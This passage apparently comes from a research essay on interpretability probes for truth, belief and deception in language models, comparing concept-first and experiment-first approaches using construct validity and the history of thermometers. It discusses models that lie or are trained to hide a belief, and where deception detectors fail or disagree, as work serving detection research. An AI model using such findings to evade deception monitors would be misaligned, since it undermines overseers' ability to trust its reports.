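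The imbalance result corrected the concept of "unsupervised". Burns had already warned that the word needs care, because a model's ordinary outputs are unsupervised only in the weak sense that nobody collected labels for its initial training. The result gave a second reason for care, because it showed that a method can use no labels in its loss and still depend on someone knowing how often the answer is "Yes". Balancing the data doesn't remove the problem, because an experimenter needs labels to do it. This meets the test for evidence against the strong form, although "unsupervised" describes the method rather than what the probe is supposed to detect.

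The difference between falsehood and intent is the oldest of the five, yet researchers have been slow to build it into their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues observe that some probes presented as deception probes are effectively trained as lie detectors. Jayabahu also tested probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, but they didn't consistently rank the model's actual lies in the game. Progress has probably been slow because negated sentences are easy to add to a dataset and label, while nobody has a comparable supply of examples with known intent.

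### The case for clarifying concepts first

MIRI's argument starts from the worry that people can build a powerful system without understanding it. Evolution produced human minds without any understanding of how they work, and developers might likewise reach human-level AI with muddled ideas about "optimization" and aiming it at a goal. Nate Soares, under whose name the post appeared, admits that if pushed to explain these words, he would "need to be careful to avoid spouting nonsense". MIRI compares this with trying to land on the Moon before discovering Newtonian mechanics or calculus, and holds that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

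MIRI also contrasts deconfusion with work that improves robustness scores on current systems, and the contrast applies well to deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues raised their average score by choosing a different probe for each dataset, which someone could do without becoming clearer about what deception is.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) gives a more specific reason to start with concepts. It grants that a model's internal states represent the world, then asks whether any of those states are beliefs. Even in people, many representations are not beliefs. Someone can imagine rain on a sunny day without making a mistake, but believing that it is raining would be a mistake. The paper holds that such standards of correctness set beliefs apart from other representations. A probe could give "it is raining" a high score in either case, and more accurate labels wouldn't help tell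 the cases apart, because they record only whether it is raining.

Only a different experiment could help show whether a model believes it is raining or merely entertains the idea. It could test whether the model recommends an umbrella because of the rain, which it should not do if it is merely entertaining the idea. To devise that test, the experimenter first needs the idea that beliefs guide action and imaginings usually don't. This supports a modest form of the concept-first view, in which the experimenter has to know something about belief beforehand but doesn't need a finished theory.

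*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes the stronger prediction that researchers would still be unable to build a reliable detector even with many more interpretability results. It proposes breaking strategic deception down into the abilities it probably requires, such as modelling oneself, modelling the user's state of mind, pursuing long-term goals and hiding one's reasoning. Researchers could then look for each of these inside a model. The post doesn't present this analysis as sufficient, since it also raises the question of which experiments would show whether these abilities have simple internal counterparts.

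Other advocates of clear concepts also want experiments, so the disagreement is mostly about the order of work. MIRI hoped to see confusions "attacked with software and experimentation". Christiano and colleagues planned to move to messier systems, and probably to experiments, once they had an approach that worked in every simple case they could think of.

The best evidence that the conceptual correction came before the experiments is Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem. It proves, without using a language model, that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. The theorem then led to their "Banana" experiment.

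Yet nobody published this short proof until the method existed and people had tried to use it. Farquhar and colleagues had themselves spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS. Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky also came to feel that their past alignment research had failed. But they were working on much larger problems, so their disappointment is weak evidence about whether careful thought helps with a word like "belief".

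### The case for learning from failed experiments

Burns complains in his post that much theoretical work on alignment is "either ungrounded or intractable", and he is just as worried that much empirical work won't carry over to superhuman systems. He says the CCS paper did not show that existing models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense". He suspects that future models will, but he doesn't know in what sense and doubts he needs to know for his purposes. On this approach, researchers look for something that behaves as a belief should and decide later how much it resembles a human belief.

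The approach works only if researchers can learn from experiments that fail. Burns gave them a claim to test when he proposed that a future model would have only a few truth-like features, whereas Farquhar and colleagues expect many. It is easier to investigate how many such features a model has than what a belief is. But a result on Chinchilla can't refute a hypothesis about superhuman models, so even this dispute is hard to settle.

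One reader said the results had changed their mind about CCS. "For me, the loss function had some mystique," the reader wrote. They had hoped that writing properties of truth into the loss would yield a robust measure of what a model thinks is true, and compared this to defining something by axioms. They lost this hope mainly because principal component analysis on the same contrast pairs did almost as well. The reader also became more cautious about the idea that models represent human concepts along straight lines, though they didn't think it had been refuted.

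The experiments provided direct evidence about the conceptual hypothesis that a few axioms are enough to find truth inside a network. Philosophers can debate whether those axioms define truth, but they can't tell by reflection whether the axioms will locate it in a particular model.

The evidence that persuaded the reader was weaker than it looked, because principal component analysis also implicitly rewards consistency. The reader had noticed this similarity and found it confusing. They also knew the two-year-old objection that CCS might find what a person would believe, and thought that *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* addressed it more directly. But the comparison of accuracy scores did the most to lower their hopes.

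The result of the "Banana" experiment seems to depend on a feature that combines the last word with the proposed answer, which also raised an unplanned question about whether models often encode such combinations. One of the researchers suggested online that they may, and a commenter replied that this would be "shocking" as a general claim about current models. The researcher agreed that it was speculative. If such combinations turned out to be common, though, being able to read a property with a probe would be weaker evidence that the model uses that property, because the model would also contain many combinations that nobody would call concepts. Saying that a model "represents" something would then mean something different.

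The strong form fails for some of the technical concepts. Researchers used to look for "the truth direction", and they now distinguish at least two such directions. Adding negated sentences made this split clearer. The concept of truth itself did not change, since everyone used it to recognise the failures.

Belief is the disputed case. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, one method should read beliefs across subject matters. They acknowledge that this goes against the spirit of many accounts of belief, which don't require internal representations. They adopted the standard for practical reasons, and what counts as uniform may change with the tools. For example, if a future method could predict which layer represents the model's belief about each sentence, beliefs represented in different layers would satisfy the standard.

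So measurement has shaped this concept of belief, but a defender of the strong form can reply that measurement replaced the old concept without correcting it. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by talking about truth instead. Anthropic's alignment blog describes recent work on weakly supervised methods as trying to steer models towards truthful outputs on tasks beyond human ability. But failed belief probes may not explain that choice, because Evans and colleagues had already recommended truthfulness in 2021 as a way to avoid disputes about belief.

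### Three explanations for a failed prediction

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed external standard. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a trait a construct. They proposed judging a test by a network of predictions that connects the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. A test of anxiety might predict how people behave before an exam and how their scores change after treatment.

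If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have checked the prediction properly. A defender of the strong form always chooses the first or the third and keeps the concept unchanged. The network makes this harder because each explanation has consequences for other predictions. If the test doesn't measure the construct, other predictions that rely on it should fail too, and if they succeed, the theory becomes more suspect.

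If deception is a single internal state that a linear probe can read, a probe trained on instructed lies should also detect lies told in role-play. Kumar's probe did no better than chance on that test, and changing the layer didn't help on average, which makes a badly designed experiment a less likely explanation. But deception could still be a single state if the probe instead learned some peculiarity of instructed lies. Deciding this requires testing more predictions of different kinds, and Gupta and colleagues have also called for stronger evidence about what deception probes detect.

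Herrmann and Levinstein's standards come close to such a network. Accuracy connects belief scores to the world, coherence connects them to one another, and use connects them to behaviour. The connection to behaviour is the weakest, because nobody has a good overall account of how a model combines beliefs with goals.

In other ways, probing has advantages that psychologists lacked in 1955. An experimenter can read every activation, alter one and rerun the model, which keeps no memory of the first run, whereas a person who has taken an anxiety test remembers it.

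### How thermometers improved

Cronbach and Meehl used temperature to show how a measure can replace the standard it was first checked against. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column agreed roughly with what they felt but gave more regular results, and eventually people trusted the thermometer over their hands. Hasok Chang (2004) examines this history in *Inventing Temperature*.

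Early experimenters needed a rule *T* = *f*(*V*) to read temperature (*T*) from the volume of mercury (*V*), but they couldn't check the rule without already knowing *T*. Belief probes have the same circularity, with activations in place of volume and beliefs in place of temperature.

Thermometer makers began with fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and with what people counted as boiling. The temperature of steam turned out to be steadier. Between the fixed points, mercury, alcohol and air thermometers gave different readings, and no theory of heat was secure enough to show which was right.

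In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another, a method that assumed very little theory. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. The disagreement showed that the mercury thermometers couldn't all be right, though agreement couldn't prove that the air thermometers were. Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration, in which scientists adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

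Regnault's test doesn't require truth labels when applied to probes. It involves training several probes of the same type on different data, or from different random starting weights, and comparing their scores on new statements. CCS would do badly on the SNLI dataset, where its accuracy varied widely with the starting weights alone. Some of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes would do well because their scores were closely correlated, but those probes might share an error.

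Independent instruments would help expose shared errors, but probing has few of them. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, which all did reasonably well on prompted lies but diverged on models trained to hide a belief. Two of the four were activation probes, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses truth probes as a second way to estimate P(real), a quantity its measures of belief depend on. It trains the probes on 1,600 statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, checks them on subjects left out of training, and then applies the same frozen probe to several altered versions of a model. If the two methods agree, that is better evidence than either alone. But those datasets don't separate truth from common belief, so the probe could be detecting either one.

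Thermometry also had better fixed points than deception research has. Simple facts about cities may serve as fixed points for truth, but Smith and colleagues regard the lack of trustworthy examples of deception as the main obstacle. Water boiled in much the same way in 1740 and 1840, whereas developers replace language models within months. A probe's direction belongs to one layer of one model, so researchers cannot reuse it on the next model. They can partly make up for this by testing new methods on the same open models, and several groups have already used Llama 3.3 70B.

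### A research programme with disputed concepts

Truth and deception probes are one research programme, and they make a good test case partly because people dispute their concepts, so we can't infer from them how often experiments in general inherit a confused concept. Many other probes target less controversial concepts. Herrmann and Levinstein mention research on how models represent subjects and plurals, and probes that recover the state of the board in Othello, where nobody disputes what it means for a black disc to be on a particular square.

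These successes suggest that probes can work when researchers know what they are looking for, which would favour clarifying concepts first. But a property such as the position of a disc may also be easy for a network to store and for an experimenter to check, so the successes don't show whether the clear concept or the easy property made the difference. A better comparison would use a property that is clearly defined but hard to detect.

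The dates show who published a distinction first, but not whether later experimenters learned it from that publication. Jayabahu cites Mallen and colleagues on the ambiguity between the correct answer and the model's output, so that influence is documented. In other cases, experimenters may have rediscovered an old distinction. The philosophers and experimenters also overlap, since Levinstein and Herrmann are philosophers who ran some of the most damaging experiments.

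Temperature is also a selected example, because its history ended in agreement. Many people who improved thermometers believed heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, and scientists later abandoned that concept but kept temperature. Work on probes spans about five years, compared with well over a century for thermometers, and it is too early to tell whether "deception" will survive as one measurable property or be split into several.
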